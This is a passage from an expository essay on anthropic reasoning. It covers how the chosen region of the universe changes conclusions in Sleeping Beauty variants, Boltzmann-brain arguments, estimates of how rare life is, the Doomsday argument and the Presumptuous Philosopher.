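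The most serious objection to Armstrong's definitions involves no copies. Researchers toss a coin. If it lands heads, they ask Beauty a question about it, and if it lands tails, they give her a false memory of having answered that question. In both cases they then ask, "Are you sure?" When she hears the original question with no memory of having answered it, she can be certain of heads. Once she has answered, her memories are the same as they would have been after tails, and simple Bayes tells her to go back to 1/2. There is never more than one Beauty in either world, so by Armstrong's definition she always knows who she is. He accepted the example and said that he would count false memories as a kind of anthropic uncertainty. The single-copy condition must therefore also require that the reasoner's memories be reliable.

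### Barlow's identical programs

Barlow replaces Beauty with robots that have removable memories and all run the same fixed program, so robots with the same information always reach the same conclusions. A random number X of robots occupy cells 1 to X, and none can see its own cell number. An ordinary observer outside can telephone any cell.

Barlow treats the robot's ignorance of its cell just like its ignorance of the coin. Each possibility is a pair, consisting of a state of the world and a cell. He then adopts two main principles. If the robot learns how many cells are occupied, it should think itself equally likely to be in any of them. And if the observer phones cell 3 and a robot answers, the two have the same information about the world and should assign the same probabilities to it. Barlow proves that only one assignment satisfies both, apart from some technical conditions:

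probability of an event = expected number of robots in worlds where it happens ÷ expected number of robots

This is SIA's weighting, which gives heads a probability of 1/3 in Sleeping Beauty. The standard halfer's assignment satisfies the principle about cells but not the principle about the telephone call. On Monday, the halfer and a visitor who shares all her information would disagree about a coin they could toss together.

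Barlow's conclusion that the standard axioms of probability are enough for these problems is compatible with Armstrong's result, though the two seem to conflict. Armstrong's proof needs the robot's probabilities before the phone call to match the outside observer's, since Beauty on Sunday is in the same position as an outsider. Barlow doesn't require that match. Standard probability can describe Beauty's beliefs from Monday onwards, but it doesn't connect them to what she believed on Sunday.

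Barlow discusses a variant called Technicolour Beauty, which can be applied to the duplication case by painting one room red and the other blue at random, so that Beauty sees the colour as soon as she wakes. At most one Beauty in any world sees red. The chance that one does is 1/2 on heads and 1 on tails, so simple Bayes gives tails a probability of 2/3. Blue gives the same answer. Beauty's probability for tails therefore rises from 1/2 to 2/3 whatever she sees, even though no two Beauties in the same world ever have the same evidence. So besides never holding two identical people at once, the region must contain nobody who splits into two people, even if the two are easy to tell apart from the start.

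### Does the observable universe contain any copies?

By Neal's figures, chance has almost certainly not produced a second copy of any human in the observable universe, but people can copy programs deliberately. Anyone can run a deterministic program twice from the same saved state with the same input, and the two runs will have identical histories. The earlier estimate, that about 140 random bits of memory make a match unlikely, doesn't apply to a program that starts with no memories. Barlow expects improvements in AI may allow experiments equivalent to Sleeping Beauty within a few decades. If such a program wondered whether its operator was running one instance or a thousand, its problem would not be basic, however small the region.

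Simulated people with our memories would be copies of us too. Armstrong thinks they would cause a worse problem than a wrong count of copies, because what simulated people see may be poor evidence about the world outside the simulation. Whoever runs a simulation of the past is unlikely to choose a fair sample of it, so any inference from the simulated world to the real one depends heavily on the prior. There is no evidence that such simulations exist, but anyone who treats the observable universe as free of copies is assuming that they don't.

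### Boltzmann brains and a limit in time

Boltzmann brains, which would form by fluctuations in almost empty space, are another possible source of copies. Azhar and colleagues put the temperature T of that space at about 2 × 10^-34 electronvolts, and the chance of a fluctuation of energy E is proportional to e^(−E/T). A kilogram of matter has an energy of about 6 × 10^35 electronvolts, so for a brain of that mass E/T is about 3 × 10^69, and the chance is around 10^(−10^69). Requiring the brain to have your memories divides the chance by a further 10^(3×10^10), which barely changes the exponent.

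Our region's past contains far too few opportunities for this to matter. Garriga and Vilenkin count 10^244 of the smallest meaningful cells in it, and even that number is negligible beside 10^(10^69). The formula describes the cold, empty future, not the warmer past, but Armstrong thinks there has probably never been a Boltzmann brain in the observable universe.

If the future has no end, a patch of space of fixed size would produce a brain with your memories after something like 10^(10^69) years, and then another, without limit. So confining a problem to a small volume is not enough to exclude copies.

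The observable universe includes only the past, so it already has a time limit. But some problems also involve the future. The Doomsday argument, for example, concerns everyone who will ever be born. For these problems, the region needs an end date, and almost any will do. One option is the death of the last ordinary stars, which should happen within a few hundred trillion years, long before copies are likely to form by chance. The universe might also end sooner than that. The physicist Don Page suggested in 2008 that because we don't resemble Boltzmann brains, the vacuum of space might be unstable and decay within billions of years.

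Choosing a closing date assumes that you live before it. You can't check this, because a Boltzmann brain with your memories also believes that it lives 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang. Hartle and Srednicki openly proposed much the same restriction. They would keep a theory full of Boltzmann brains and add the assumption that we are located near a big bang. Like their other assumptions about which copy we are, this one faces the objection already raised, that such assumptions can rescue almost any theory.

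The physicist Richard Gott tried to exclude Boltzmann brains by arguing that they are not intelligent observers, because they dissolve too quickly to pass a Turing test, which checks whether a machine can converse like a human. Azhar and colleagues reply that any actual test has a finite number of questions, so in a large enough universe, the brains that last long enough to answer them all would still outnumber ordinary people.

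Page also argued that ordinary Bayesian reasoning refutes these theories, since a typical Boltzmann brain would not have experiences as orderly as ours. Azhar and colleagues doubt this, because the argument relies on the reader's ability to follow and check it, which a Boltzmann brain would not have. They compare two theories instead. On theory 1, everyone with your memories is an ordinary observer. On theory 2, only a fraction q of them are, and the rest are Boltzmann brains. If the theories are equally probable at the outset and q is 10^-20, the possibilities are as follows:

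| | You are an ordinary observer | You are a Boltzmann brain |
|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Theory 2 | 5 × 10^-21 | almost 1/2 |

They reject theory 2, even though no evidence can refute it, because the only likely case in which you can do science is the one where theory 1 is true.

The table also shows that a closing date is safe on theory 1, where it leaves out nobody who could be you. On theory 2, setting a closing date to keep the brains out of the calculation means assuming that you are not one of them, which has a probability of 5 × 10^-21.

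## How does the size of the region change what our existence says about the rarity of life?

The region must be small enough to rule out copies of you, but both a single galaxy and a space trillions of times larger than the observable universe are well below that limit. Whether the choice between them matters depends on how much of your evidence you use.

Suppose that each star has a 1 in 10^10 chance of producing observers on theory A, and a 1 in 10^20 chance on theory B. You could describe your evidence coarsely, as "some observer exists", or fully, as "someone with exactly my memories exists". Suppose also that, on either theory, a star with observers has a 1 in 10^30 chance of producing someone with your memories. Each star's chance of producing such a person is then 10^-40 on theory A and 10^-50 on theory B. For each description, the table gives the factor by which the evidence favours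 theory A, calculated with the formula for at least one success.

| Region | Number of stars | "Some observer exists" | "Someone with exactly my memories exists" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One star | 1 | 10^10 | 10^10 |
| A galaxy | 10^11 | 10^9 | 10^10 |
| The observable universe | 10^22 | 1 | 10^10 |
| A much larger region | 10^45 | 1 | 10^5 |
| A larger region still | 10^60 | 1 | 1 |

In a galaxy, theory A predicts about ten stars with observers, so at least one is almost certain, while theory B gives only a one-in-a-billion chance of any. In the observable universe, theory A predicts a trillion such stars and theory B predicts a hundred. Both theories make observers practically certain there, so the existence of observers favours neither.

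With the full evidence, the probabilities under theories A and B at first both grow in proportion to the number of stars, so their ratio stays the same. The ratio begins to fall at about 10^40 stars, where theory A predicts one person with your memories, and reaches 1 at about 10^50, where theory B also predicts one. The size of the region therefore matters for the full evidence only once copies of you become likely. With the coarse evidence, the same fall happens between 10^10 and 10^20 stars.

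The 1 in 10^30 figure corresponds to only about 100 random bits of memory. By Neal's estimate of how much people remember, copies become likely only in regions of around 10^(3×10^10) stars. Conditioning on the full evidence gives the same answer for every region smaller than that.

### Which description of the evidence is right?

SIA and FNC both use the full evidence. The coarse description goes back to the physicist Brandon Carter, who argued in 1983 that life on Earth is no evidence that life usually arises on planets like ours, because we could not have found ourselves anywhere else. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) treats his argument as a case of the problem of "old evidence", the question of how a fact you already knew can support a theory. It cites examples in which our existence clearly is evidence, and evaluates the likelihoods from before life began.

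Brewer and colleagues start from the full evidence and still arrive at the coarse column, because they add a random draw from all observers to FNC. If there are N places where life could start, and each has a chance q of producing observers, the probability of your evidence is

ε × (1 − (1 − q)^N)

where ε is the tiny chance that a given observer has your memories. Since ε is the same on every theory, it cancels, and what remains is the probability that there are any observers at all. Your existence therefore counts only against values of q below about 1/N.

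They object that FNC draws too strong a conclusion from too little evidence. They imagine Alice, who has spent her life in a cell and knows no astronomy. She splits q into two factors, the chance that life arises and the chance that life leads to observers, and considers every power of ten equally likely for each. Under FNC, her existence makes her 99.9% sure that life arises in more than one in a thousand suitable places.

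That is a surprising amount to learn in a cell, but their alternative has a drawback too. It needs a value for N, which depends on how much of the universe you count. In an infinite universe, N is infinite and Alice learns nothing. Brewer and colleagues use a million habitable planets for illustration and say the true number may be much larger.

The number of planets also matters in their version of the argument from how early life began. They assume that life appeared on Earth after half a billion years, out of a possible 10 billion. Their formula then favours the best-fitting rate, about two origins per billion years on each planet, over a very slow rate by only about 7 to 1. A rate is hard to reconcile with our existence only if it is so low that life would probably not have started on any planet. That limit is about one origin per planet in 10^16 years if there are a million planets,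 and a million times lower if there are a trillion.

### Life in an inflated universe

*Emergence of life in an inflationary universe* (Totani, 2019) uses a region far larger than the observable universe to explain how life could have begun by chance. Many biologists think that early life depended on RNA, a chain molecule related to DNA, both to store information and to speed up chemical reactions. RNA is built from four kinds of link, called nucleotides. Chains of fewer than 25 nucleotides show no specific function, but there is reasonable hope of finding one that can copy itself at lengths above 40 to 60. The RNA-copying molecules made in the laboratory are more than 100 nucleotides long. Without enzymes, however, recent experiments have conclusively produced chains of only about ten.

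Totani assumed the most conservative process, in which nucleotides attach to a chain one at a time and at random. Each chain gains about one nucleotide on average before the raw material runs out, and the chance of gaining L of them falls roughly as 1/L!, where L! is the product of all the whole numbers up to L. The chain also needs the right sequence, and there are 4^L sequences to choose from. Against this, an average star provides about 5 × 10^32 attempts. That figure assumes 10^25 nucleotides in ponds on a young planet, a fresh cycle every year for half a billion years, and one habitable planet for every ten stars. The number of stars needed to expect one origin of life is therefore about

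L! × 4^L ÷ (5 × 10^32)

For a chain of 40 nucleotides, this comes to roughly 10^39 stars. The observable universe has 10^22, so the chance that such a chain would form anywhere in it is about 1 in 10^17.

The observable universe is probably only a small part of what inflation produced. For inflation to explain why the part we can see is so flat and uniform, it must have stretched distances by a factor of at least e^60, or about 10^26. If it had lasted only just long enough for this, the uniform region would now be the same size as the observable universe, which Totani considers an unlikely coincidence. If inflation lasted twice as long, the region is 10^26 times wider than the observable universe, with 10^78 times the volume and 10^100 stars.

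| Region | Number of stars | Longest working RNA chain to expect |
|---|---|---|
| One star | 1 | 21 nucleotides |
| A galaxy | 10^11 | 27 |
| The observable universe | 10^22 | 32 |
| Inflation lasting twice the minimum | 10^100 | 66 |
| Inflation lasting three times the minimum | 10^178 | 97 |
| Inflation lasting four times the minimum | 10^256 | 127 |

In the larger regions, a self-copying chain is likely to form somewhere, even though it is very unlikely to form in any given observable universe. Totani suggests this explains the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens when there are so many stars. Earth may be the only inhabited planet we could ever detect, even if there are countless others.

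The biologist Eugene Koonin had earlier made a similar argument using eternal inflation, which produces infinitely many stars. Life must then arise however improbable it is. Totani chose a finite region because it could turn out to have too few stars to expect life. For example, 10^100 stars would not be enough if life needed a chain of 100 nucleotides.

Totani's region of 10^100 stars is also far too small for duplicates. Neal's generous count of 10^42 observers for 10^22 stars is 10^20 per star, so 10^100 stars would have 10^120 observers, still negligible compared with the number of possible memories. The origin of life is as much a basic problem in Totani's region as in the observable universe, and the need to avoid copies gives no reason to prefer either region.

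### Does our existence count against random assembly?

Suppose the alternative to random assembly is some unknown chemical process that starts life around one star in ten. The fact that life exists somewhere, taken alone, favours this process by about 10^17 to 1 in the observable universe, but favours neither explanation in a region with 10^100 stars. Totani relies on this, reasoning that we would find ourselves on a planet where life had started however rare such planets were. The full evidence, however, favours the faster process by about 10^38 to 1 in both regions, because your chance of existing depends on how likely life is to arise on a given planet. Someone who accepts SIA or FNC can agree with all of Totani's calculations and still conclude that a faster process is almost certainly responsible, unless they considered one extraordinarily unlikely to begin with.

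Totani also has an argument that does not depend on anthropic reasoning. The expected chain length grows only from 21 to 32 nucleotides as the region grows from one star to the whole observable universe. It would be a remarkable coincidence if life needed a chain of exactly the length that makes about one origin per planetary system likely. Life therefore probably starts either many times in each system or almost never. Totani favours "almost never", because there is no sign that life began more than once on Earth and nobody has seen it begin in a laboratory. The evidence is only moderately strong, because established organisms would probably eat any newcomer and laboratory experiments are tiny compared with a planet.

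Totani says the estimate of attempts per star could be wrong by more than ten powers of ten. An error of that size would change the required number of stars by the same factor, which is small compared with the factor of 10^78 between the two regions. The assumption that chains grow only within a single cycle matters more. If a fifth of the chains survived each cycle and kept growing for five cycles, we could expect a chain of 42 nucleotides within the observable universe, and life might have begun there more than once.

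*Cosmology, astrobiology, and the RNA world. Just add quintessential water* (2020) disputes both the chemistry and the cosmology. It proposes that tiny clusters of water molecules act as catalysts for joining nucleotides, which would make life more likely wherever there is water, and it replaces inflation with a non-inflating or cyclic universe. The chemical claim matters more here because if RNA forms easily, life doesn't need a vast region in which to start, whether or not inflation happened.

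Finding life with a separate origin would help settle how rare life is. Totani accepts that such a discovery would point to a much faster process than random assembly, but expects the chance of detecting such life to be negligible.

### How many planets should we count?

Balbi and Lingam (2023), in *Beyond Mediocrity*, calculated how our existence limits the probability that life arises on a habitable planet. They used the coarse evidence that life has appeared on at least one planet in the Milky Way. They cite Totani's work as a striking example of how low estimates of this probability can be.

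Their results depend heavily on the prior. Someone who begins by considering every power of ten equally likely can conclude the following with 95% confidence:

| Habitable planets in the Milky Way | Life arises on at least |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1 planet in 67 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 18,000 |
| 10 million | 1 in 10 million |

The lower limit on the probability of life arising on a planet is roughly inversely proportional to the number of planets, so our existence guarantees only about one inhabited planet, our own. Balbi and Lingam conclude, surprisingly, that if habitable planets are rare, life probably arises easily on those that exist. Optimists and pessimists, whose priors favour high or low probabilities, hardly change their minds.

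The same calculation can be applied to regions other than the Milky Way. The observable universe could contain around 10^18 planets. With that many, life somewhere would be almost certain even at the lowest probability that Balbi and Lingam considered, 1 in 10^15, so the evidence that life exists somewhere would leave the prior as it was. With the full evidence, the same prior gives a limit of 1 planet in 20 however many planets the region contains, as long as copies are unlikely. But Brewer and colleagues found this kind of conclusion too strong in Alice's case.

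### Habitable zones in the galaxy

In 1983, the astrophysicist Leonid Marochnik proposed a limit on where life can arise. In his theory, planets like Earth form only around stars at a certain distance from the centre of the galaxy. Stars at this distance orbit at nearly the same speed as the density waves that make up the spiral arms, so they keep their place relative to the arms. This zone contains a fraction f of the galaxy's stars, perhaps between 1% and 10%. Neal compares Marochnik's theory with a "planets everywhere" theory that has no such restriction, and supposes that the two seem equally likely at the outset.

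Before anyone measures the Sun's position, there are more places where you might have arisen under the "planets everywhere" theory, so FNC and SIA both give odds of f to 1 for Marochnik's theory, or 1 to 100 if f is 1%. Then astronomers find that the Sun is in the zone. This was certain under Marochnik's theory and had probability f under the other, so the odds are multiplied by 1/f and return to even. Planets outside the zone no longer affect the odds, since nobody on them would remember living inside it.

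Under SSA, by contrast, our existence leaves the odds between the two theories even, provided that observers are almost certain to exist on both. Learning that the Sun is in the zone then raises the odds to 1/f in favour of Marochnik's theory, or 100 to 1 if f is 1%. Whether observers are almost certain to exist again depends on the region. If each eligible star has a 1 in 10^10 chance of producing observers, Marochnik's theory predicts 0.1 stars with observers in a galaxy of 10^11 stars, compared with ten on the other theory. Our existence would then favour "planets everywhere" by about 10 to 1 if we count only one galaxy, but neither theory if we count the observable universe.

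Neal compares the question to working out whether a species of fish lives only in acidic lakes or in all lakes. Finding the fish in a nearby lake that you know is acidic does not help you decide. You would need to look in a lake that isn't acidic.

Neal also imagines intelligent beings who live in the atmospheres of stars, a dozen in every star under either theory. Those in our Sun have the same data as we do, and they exist whether or not planets are common. Ordinary reasoning takes them to odds of f when they learn that the Sun has an inhabited planet, then to even odds when they learn where the Sun is. Humans who use SSA with a reference class of planet-dwellers end at 1/f, so they disagree with the star-beings despite having the same data. Including both kinds of being in the reference class removes the disagreement. But then everyone ends at 1/f if star-beings are few and at even odds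 if there are trillions in each star, although their number seems irrelevant to where planets form. Neal takes this as strong evidence for the answer that SIA and FNC give.

### What the night sky tells you about where you could be

Under FNC, your memories also limit the region. You have probably seen photographs of distant galaxies. An observer in another galaxy would see them from a different angle, at a different size or not at all, so nobody there could have exactly your memories. This assumes the universe is not so large that another galaxy has the same view by chance.

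All the places where you might have arisen are therefore in our galaxy. Neal points out that Marochnik's theory must then hold for this galaxy, not just for most galaxies. If you knew that ours was an exception where planets form everywhere, the number of habitable planets in other galaxies would not affect your odds.

The same reasoning could shrink the region further. A planet in a distant part of the Milky Way would have different proportions of the chemical elements, different levels of cosmic radiation and a different night sky. Neal compares this to being shown photographs of a house that is in either India or Canada. An expert on architecture could probably tell which, while someone else would have to treat both countries as possible. Similarly, someone who knew enough about the galaxy could work out where Earth is from everyday facts. Everyone else has to include the whole galaxy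 in the calculation because they lack that knowledge, even though a person with their memories could not really have been born on the far side of it.

### The absence of visitors

In the calculations so far, FNC favours higher densities of life without limit. Neal derives a limit from the fact that we have seen no aliens. A species whose settlements spread at 1% of the speed of light could reach most of the galaxy in around 10 million years, a small fraction of the galaxy's age. Someone with your memories can exist only if no such species colonised Earth before humans evolved or has made itself known to us since.

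Let p be the chance that someone with your memories arises here if nobody interferes. Neal assumes that whatever makes you more likely also makes other technological species more likely, so their density is proportional to p. Let f now stand for how likely such species are to survive, travel and make contact. V measures the opportunities for interference, added up over every place and time from which a species could have affected us. The expected number of species that interfere is then f × p × V, and if they act independently, the chance that there are none is e^(−fpV). So

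probability that someone with your memories exists = p × e^(−fpV)

The factor p increases the weight of theories on which life is common, while the exponential reduces it. Their product is greatest when fpV = 1, meaning the expected number of interfering species is one. The chance of seeing none is then 37%, so we should not be surprised that we appear to be alone.

The region in this model is our past light cone, the places and times from which light could have reached us by now. A species outside it cannot have affected us. The size of this region matters even with full evidence. Suppose one in ten of the species that have arisen in our galaxy would have made itself known. Theory A predicts ten species and one contact, so the lack of contact reduces its advantage over theory B from 10 billion to about 3.7 billion. Now suppose the light cone contains a trillion species on theory A and a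 hundred on theory B, and we would have noticed one in a billion. Theory A then predicts a thousand contacts, and the chance of none is about 10^-434, so theory B is ahead by 10^424 to 1.

The speed of light sets the boundary here, so nobody has to choose it. But nobody knows f or V, so Neal gives p and f wide priors, whose 95% ranges span factors of about 100,000 and 1,000, and calculates the effect on single steps within them. A step towards intelligent life might be the evolution of many-celled organisms from single cells, and a step towards contact might be a civilisation avoiding self-destruction. The probability of each step has a prior mean of 0.111.

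| V | Mean chance of one step towards intelligent life | Mean chance of one step towards contact |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.137 | 0.111 |
| 0.1 | 0.120 | 0.097 |
| 1 | 0.116 | 0.093 |
| 10 | 0.111 | 0.089 |

If no species could interfere, your existence makes the step towards intelligent life noticeably more probable. When V is 10, that effect has almost gone, and the step towards contact becomes less probable. Neal finds this disturbing because humanity would also have to avoid self-destruction to take that step. He calls this a "doomsday" aspect of the analysis but distinguishes it from the Doomsday argument. It is much milder, and it rests on the observation that nobody has visited us, not on how many people were born before us.

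### The other horizons

The observable universe is a sphere of space that includes galaxies as they are today, whereas our past light cone includes only the part of each galaxy's history from which light has had time to reach us. The light cone therefore covers the history of nearby galaxies up to the recent past, but only the early history of distant ones. A civilisation that arose last year in a galaxy 30 billion light-years away is inside the observable universe but outside our past light cone.

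*The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord 2021) describes several other boundaries. The distances are comoving, so they give an object's distance today and leave out future expansion.

| Boundary | Radius in billions of light-years | Volume compared with the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| Round-trip limit: the furthest anyone could go and still return | about 8 | 0.6% |
| Hubble volume: galaxies beyond it recede faster than light | 14.4 | 3% |
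| Affectable universe: everything we could ever influence from now on | 16.5 | 4.5% |
| Observable universe | 46.4 | 100% |
| Eventually observable universe: everything visible from here, given unlimited time | 62.9 | 250% |
| Ultimately observable universe: everything our descendants could see by travelling | 79.4 | 500% |

Light can travel at most 62.9 billion light-years, the sum of the radii of the observable and affectable universes. A ray that set out at the Big Bang and is passing Earth now has covered 46.4 billion light-years and has 16.5 billion to go. The limit exists because the expansion of space is speeding up, so light will eventually be unable to cross the growing gaps between groups of galaxies. These figures assume that the acceleration continues, and Ord notes that some evidence casts doubt on the standard model that predicts it.

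The relevant boundary depends on the question. The past light cone is the relevant region for whether aliens should already have reached us. The affectable universe is relevant for whether a signal sent today could ever reach us, since its radius is also the greatest distance from which an event happening now could affect us. The ultimately observable universe is relevant for whether anyone could test a claim about distant galaxies, even in principle.

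Cosmologists call the edge of the affectable universe an event horizon. Ellis and Uzan (2016), in *Causal structures in inflation*, stress that event horizons play no role in observational cosmology, so this boundary is a poor choice for weighing evidence we already have. *The Evolution of Our Local Cosmic Domain* (2010) instead defines an "effective horizon", which encloses only the matter and events that contributed significantly to our surroundings. This region is smaller than the observable universe because matter moves much more slowly than light. Someone who relies on coarse evidence and chooses this region would therefore find that our existence is stronger evidence about how easily life arises.

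For most purposes, the choice among Ord's boundaries matters little. The ultimately observable universe has about 111 times the volume of the affectable universe, but Ord's estimate of the number of stars in the affectable universe is uncertain by a factor of 100, from 10^21 to 10^23. By Totani's formula, a hundred times as many stars would lengthen the RNA chain we could expect by about one nucleotide, whereas doubling the duration of inflation would lengthen it by 34.

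## How does the region change arguments from the number of observers?

The Doomsday argument uses your place in the order of human births to estimate how many people there will ever be. The Presumptuous Philosopher argument uses your existence to estimate how many observers the universe contains. Both estimates depend on which observers you count, and they can change by a factor of a trillion between two regions even when both are far too small to hold a copy of you.

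### The Doomsday argument for humans alone

Carter devised the Doomsday argument in the early 1980s, and the philosopher John Leslie was the first to publish it. Ćirković explains it in *Is Many Likelier Than Few?* with two urns, one holding ten numbered balls and the other a million. You pick an urn without knowing which is which, draw a ball at random and find that it is number 7. The chance of that was 1 in 10 with the small urn and 1 in a million with the large one, so the odds are now 100,000 to 1 that you picked the small urn.

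The argument treats people as numbered balls, with birth rank as the number. Neal works through a version with two futures that seem equally likely. Either humanity dies out after 10^11 people have lived, or it colonises the galaxy and the total reaches 10^14. You are roughly the 60 billionth person. Under SSA, with all humans as the reference class, your chance of having any particular birth rank is 1/N, where N is the number of humans who ever live. Your rank is therefore 1,000 times as probable if humanity dies out early, and the probability of colonising the galaxy falls from 1/2 to about 1/1,000. If colonists would settle 10 billion stars with 10 billion people each, the odds against colonisation become a billion to one.

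The shift comes entirely from indexical evidence. At least 60 billion people are born in either future, so that fact leaves the odds even.

Neal thinks the argument must be wrong, mainly because the result depends on who counts as human. Suppose archaeologists discover that an extra 10^11 people lived in ancient China. Your rank rises to 1.6 × 10^11, so the total for the short future must rise too, say to 2 × 10^11. A discovery about ancient China would then cut the odds against colonising the galaxy from 1,000 to 1 to 500 to 1. Counting groups instead of individuals can reverse the conclusion. The world now has a single intellectual community, since everyone can communicate. If civilisation collapsed, there would be many again, while colonists who stayed in touch would still form one. Someone who reasons as if theirs were a random community should therefore expect colonisation.

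The same reasoning applies to rankings unrelated to time. Suppose you live in a Himalayan village of 100 people, which visitors say is the highest in the world, and you don't know whether the world's population is a few million or a few billion. You are a thousand times as likely to be among the 100 highest people if the population is a few million, so by Doomsday reasoning you should become almost certain that the smaller figure is correct.

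### Adding other civilisations

All this assumes that only humans count. If the region contains other civilisations, their members could also belong to the reference class, and the conclusion about humanity's future quickly weakens.

Suppose each civilisation independently has an even chance of stopping at 10^11 people or growing to 10^14. Under SSA, you reason as if you were a random person from all the civilisations. You then learn that you are among the first 10^11 people in yours.

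| Civilisations in the region | Odds against a long future for yours |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 to 1 |
| 2 | 334 to 1 |
| 11 | 1.7 to 1 |
| 101 | 1.02 to 1 |

If your civilisation is the only one in the region, a long future makes the reference class a thousand times larger and your early rank a thousand times less probable. If the region contains a hundred others, about fifty of them grow large anyway, so the total number of observers hardly depends on what happens to yours.

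Knobe and colleagues showed that the cancellation is exact in an infinite universe. Before you know your birth rank, you are more likely to be in a long-lived civilisation than a short-lived one, because long-lived civilisations have more people. Learning that you were born early exactly cancels this effect, so your chance of being in a long-lived civilisation equals the fraction of civilisations that are long-lived.

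The cancellation requires you to know that fraction. If you don't, the Doomsday argument returns as an argument about what usually happens to civilisations, which Knobe and colleagues called "universal doomsday". Let f be the fraction of civilisations that are long-lived, and R the number of times more people they have than the short-lived ones. The chance that a random observer was born as early as we were is

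1 ÷ (1 + f(R − 1))

If R is a million, the chance of being born early is 1 when no civilisation lasts, 1/2 when one in a million does, and about 1 in 500,000 when half of them do. Being born early is therefore strong evidence that few civilisations last, so ours probably won't.

Knobe and colleagues therefore distinguished threats to us alone from threats to civilisations everywhere. Whether a particular asteroid is on course for Earth has no bearing on the fate of other civilisations, so their argument gives no reason to think a collision likelier than astronomers estimate. But the process that forms solar systems might leave most of them with a great many asteroids. That would shorten the lives of civilisations everywhere, so the argument makes it more probable. Similarly, the argument gives no reason to worry more about one nearby star exploding, but it does give reason to worry more that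 supernovas are deadlier than scientists believe.

### How bad is universal doomsday?

Knobe and colleagues concluded that almost all civilisations are short-lived, unless we had previously thought long-lived ones much more common. They applied Bayes' rule to the frequency of short-lived civilisations as if it were a degree of belief. Austin Gerig objected in *The Doomsday Argument in Many Worlds* (2012) that the rule should apply to our beliefs in different theories about that frequency. If the only two theories are that every civilisation is short-lived and that every one is long-lived, Knobe and colleagues' conclusion still follows.

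The doomsday argument becomes much milder with a wider range of theories. In *Universal Doomsday*, Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013) first treated every value of f between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which gives our civilisation a 1/2 chance of a long future. If R is a million, our early birth reduces that chance to about 7%. The traditional argument reduces it from the same 1/2 to one in a million.

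The two results differ because a uniform prior gives little probability to very small values of f. For instance, the probability that f is below 1/1,000 is only 1/1,000. The evidence strongly favours small values, but they start out so improbable that each tenfold range of f between one in a million and 1 ends up with about the same probability. The chance of a long future therefore falls by a factor proportional to the logarithm of R rather than to R.

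The chance of a long future shrinks as the number of dangers grows. Gerig and colleagues considered several independent threats, each with its own unknown survival rate. With two threats and R equal to one million, the chance of a long future falls from 25% to 1%, and with five it falls from about 3% to 0.02%.

We don't know how many threats there are, and the answer depends heavily on the prior we choose for that number. Suppose half of all civilisations survive each threat and we expect about three threats. The chance of survival is then around 40% before we consider birth ranks. If the probability of large numbers of threats falls as fast as the tail of a bell curve, the update lowers that chance to 2% or 3%. If each additional threat is only a quarter less probable than the one before, and R is a billion, the chance falls to about 4 in a million. The two priors look almost the same at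 the start, but being born early can multiply the probability of a world where nearly everyone dies by up to R, so a slightly thicker tail greatly lowers the chance of survival.

The traditional argument reappears in this framework if all civilisations must share the same fate, because other civilisations then make no difference. So even in a large region, the strength of the argument depends on how closely the fates of civilisations are linked, just as the update about inhabited planets depended on how closely planets are linked.

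The same reasoning leads some people to doubt SSA. The physicist Ken Olum argued in 2004 that some species should be able to colonise their galaxies, and that even if only a modest fraction did, they would contain nearly all observers. We don't belong to such a species, which Olum treated as a conflict between observation and anthropic reasoning. Neal points out that this is essentially the Doomsday argument, except that Olum is too confident in colonisation to accept its conclusion. He adds that a universe of the size we observe is probably enough to raise the puzzle, so infinity has little to do with it.

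### Rowing from the edge of a lake

SIA removes the argument in all its forms. It multiplies the prior probability of a total of N humans by N, which cancels the 1/N chance of having your birth rank. The same happens with many civilisations, because SIA favours universes where long-lived ones are common. Gerig and colleagues say that this would cancel their result completely, and that they disagree among themselves about whether to accept SIA.

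Conditioning on your full memories gives the same answer without multiplying and dividing. According to Neal, the probability that somebody exists with birth rank 60 billion and all your other memories is the same whether 10^11 or 10^14 people eventually live, because either total includes a 60 billionth person. If the region contains many species, the probability depends on how many of them reach 60 billion members, not on what happens to them later. As long as copies are unlikely, there is no Doomsday shift whether you count humans alone or a trillion civilisations.

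Armstrong illustrates the point with the example of rowing across a lake that could be 200 metres, 10 kilometres or 100 kilometres wide. You consider the three widths equally likely. After 50 metres, you have not reached the other side. You were certain to pass the 50-metre mark on any of the three lakes, so the probabilities stay at 1/3 each. You can't conclude that the lake is probably the small one because you would otherwise be unusually early in the crossing. Although 99% of any crossing lies outside its first 1%, this doesn't help you estimate the width while you are still rowing.

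The Doomsday reasoning would be right if a helicopter had dropped you at a random point along the crossing. You would then have a 1/4 chance of landing within 50 metres of the starting shore on the smallest lake, 1/200 on the next and 1/2,000 on the largest. If you did land there, you could be about 98% sure that you were on the smallest lake. The disagreement is over whether a birth rank is more like that random drop point or like the distance covered so far by someone who set out from the shore. SSA treats you as someone who might have been born at any point in human history. On the other view, humanity has got as far as its 60 billionth member, who was always going to find that the future hadn't happened yet.

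### The Presumptuous Philosopher

SIA's way out of the Doomsday argument leads to a well-known objection from Bostrom. In his thought experiment, physicists in 2100 have narrowed the search for a theory of everything to two candidates. One predicts a trillion trillion observers, and the other predicts a trillion trillion trillion. The physicists are about to run a simple experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them not to bother. The second theory predicts a trillion times as many observers, so by SIA it is a trillion times as probable. Neal notes that the philosopher would hardly change his mind if the experiment favored the first theory, because the chance that it was fraudulent, badly run or unlucky is much greater than one in a trillion.

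Neal argues that the story combines two cases, one where theories disagree about how big the universe is and one where they disagree about how densely observers occupy a universe of agreed size. In his example of the first case, theory A has 10^24 galaxies and theory B has 10^12, and observers are equally common in each galaxy. Theory A gives a trillion times as many chances for someone with your memories to exist. So if the theories are initially equally plausible, SIA and FNC both favour A by a trillion to one.

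If you count only the observable universe, which has about 10^11 galaxies, the odds between the two theories stay even. Both theories predict a region like this, with the same number of galaxies and the same density of observers, so someone with your memories is equally likely to exist in it on either theory. The philosopher's conclusion no longer follows, because the theories disagree only about what lies outside this region.

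The table compares this with two theories about the same universe, one of which makes each star a thousand times as likely to produce observers as the other does. The comparison assumes that species in different star systems never affect each other, and that observers are certain to exist under every theory.

| Rule | Theories differ in size (10^24 or 10^12 galaxies) | Theories differ in density (by a factor of 1,000) |
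|---|---|---|
| SIA or FNC, whole universe | A trillion to 1 for the larger | 1,000 to 1 for the denser |
| SIA or FNC, observable universe | Even | 1,000 to 1 for the denser |
| SSA, either region | Even | Even |

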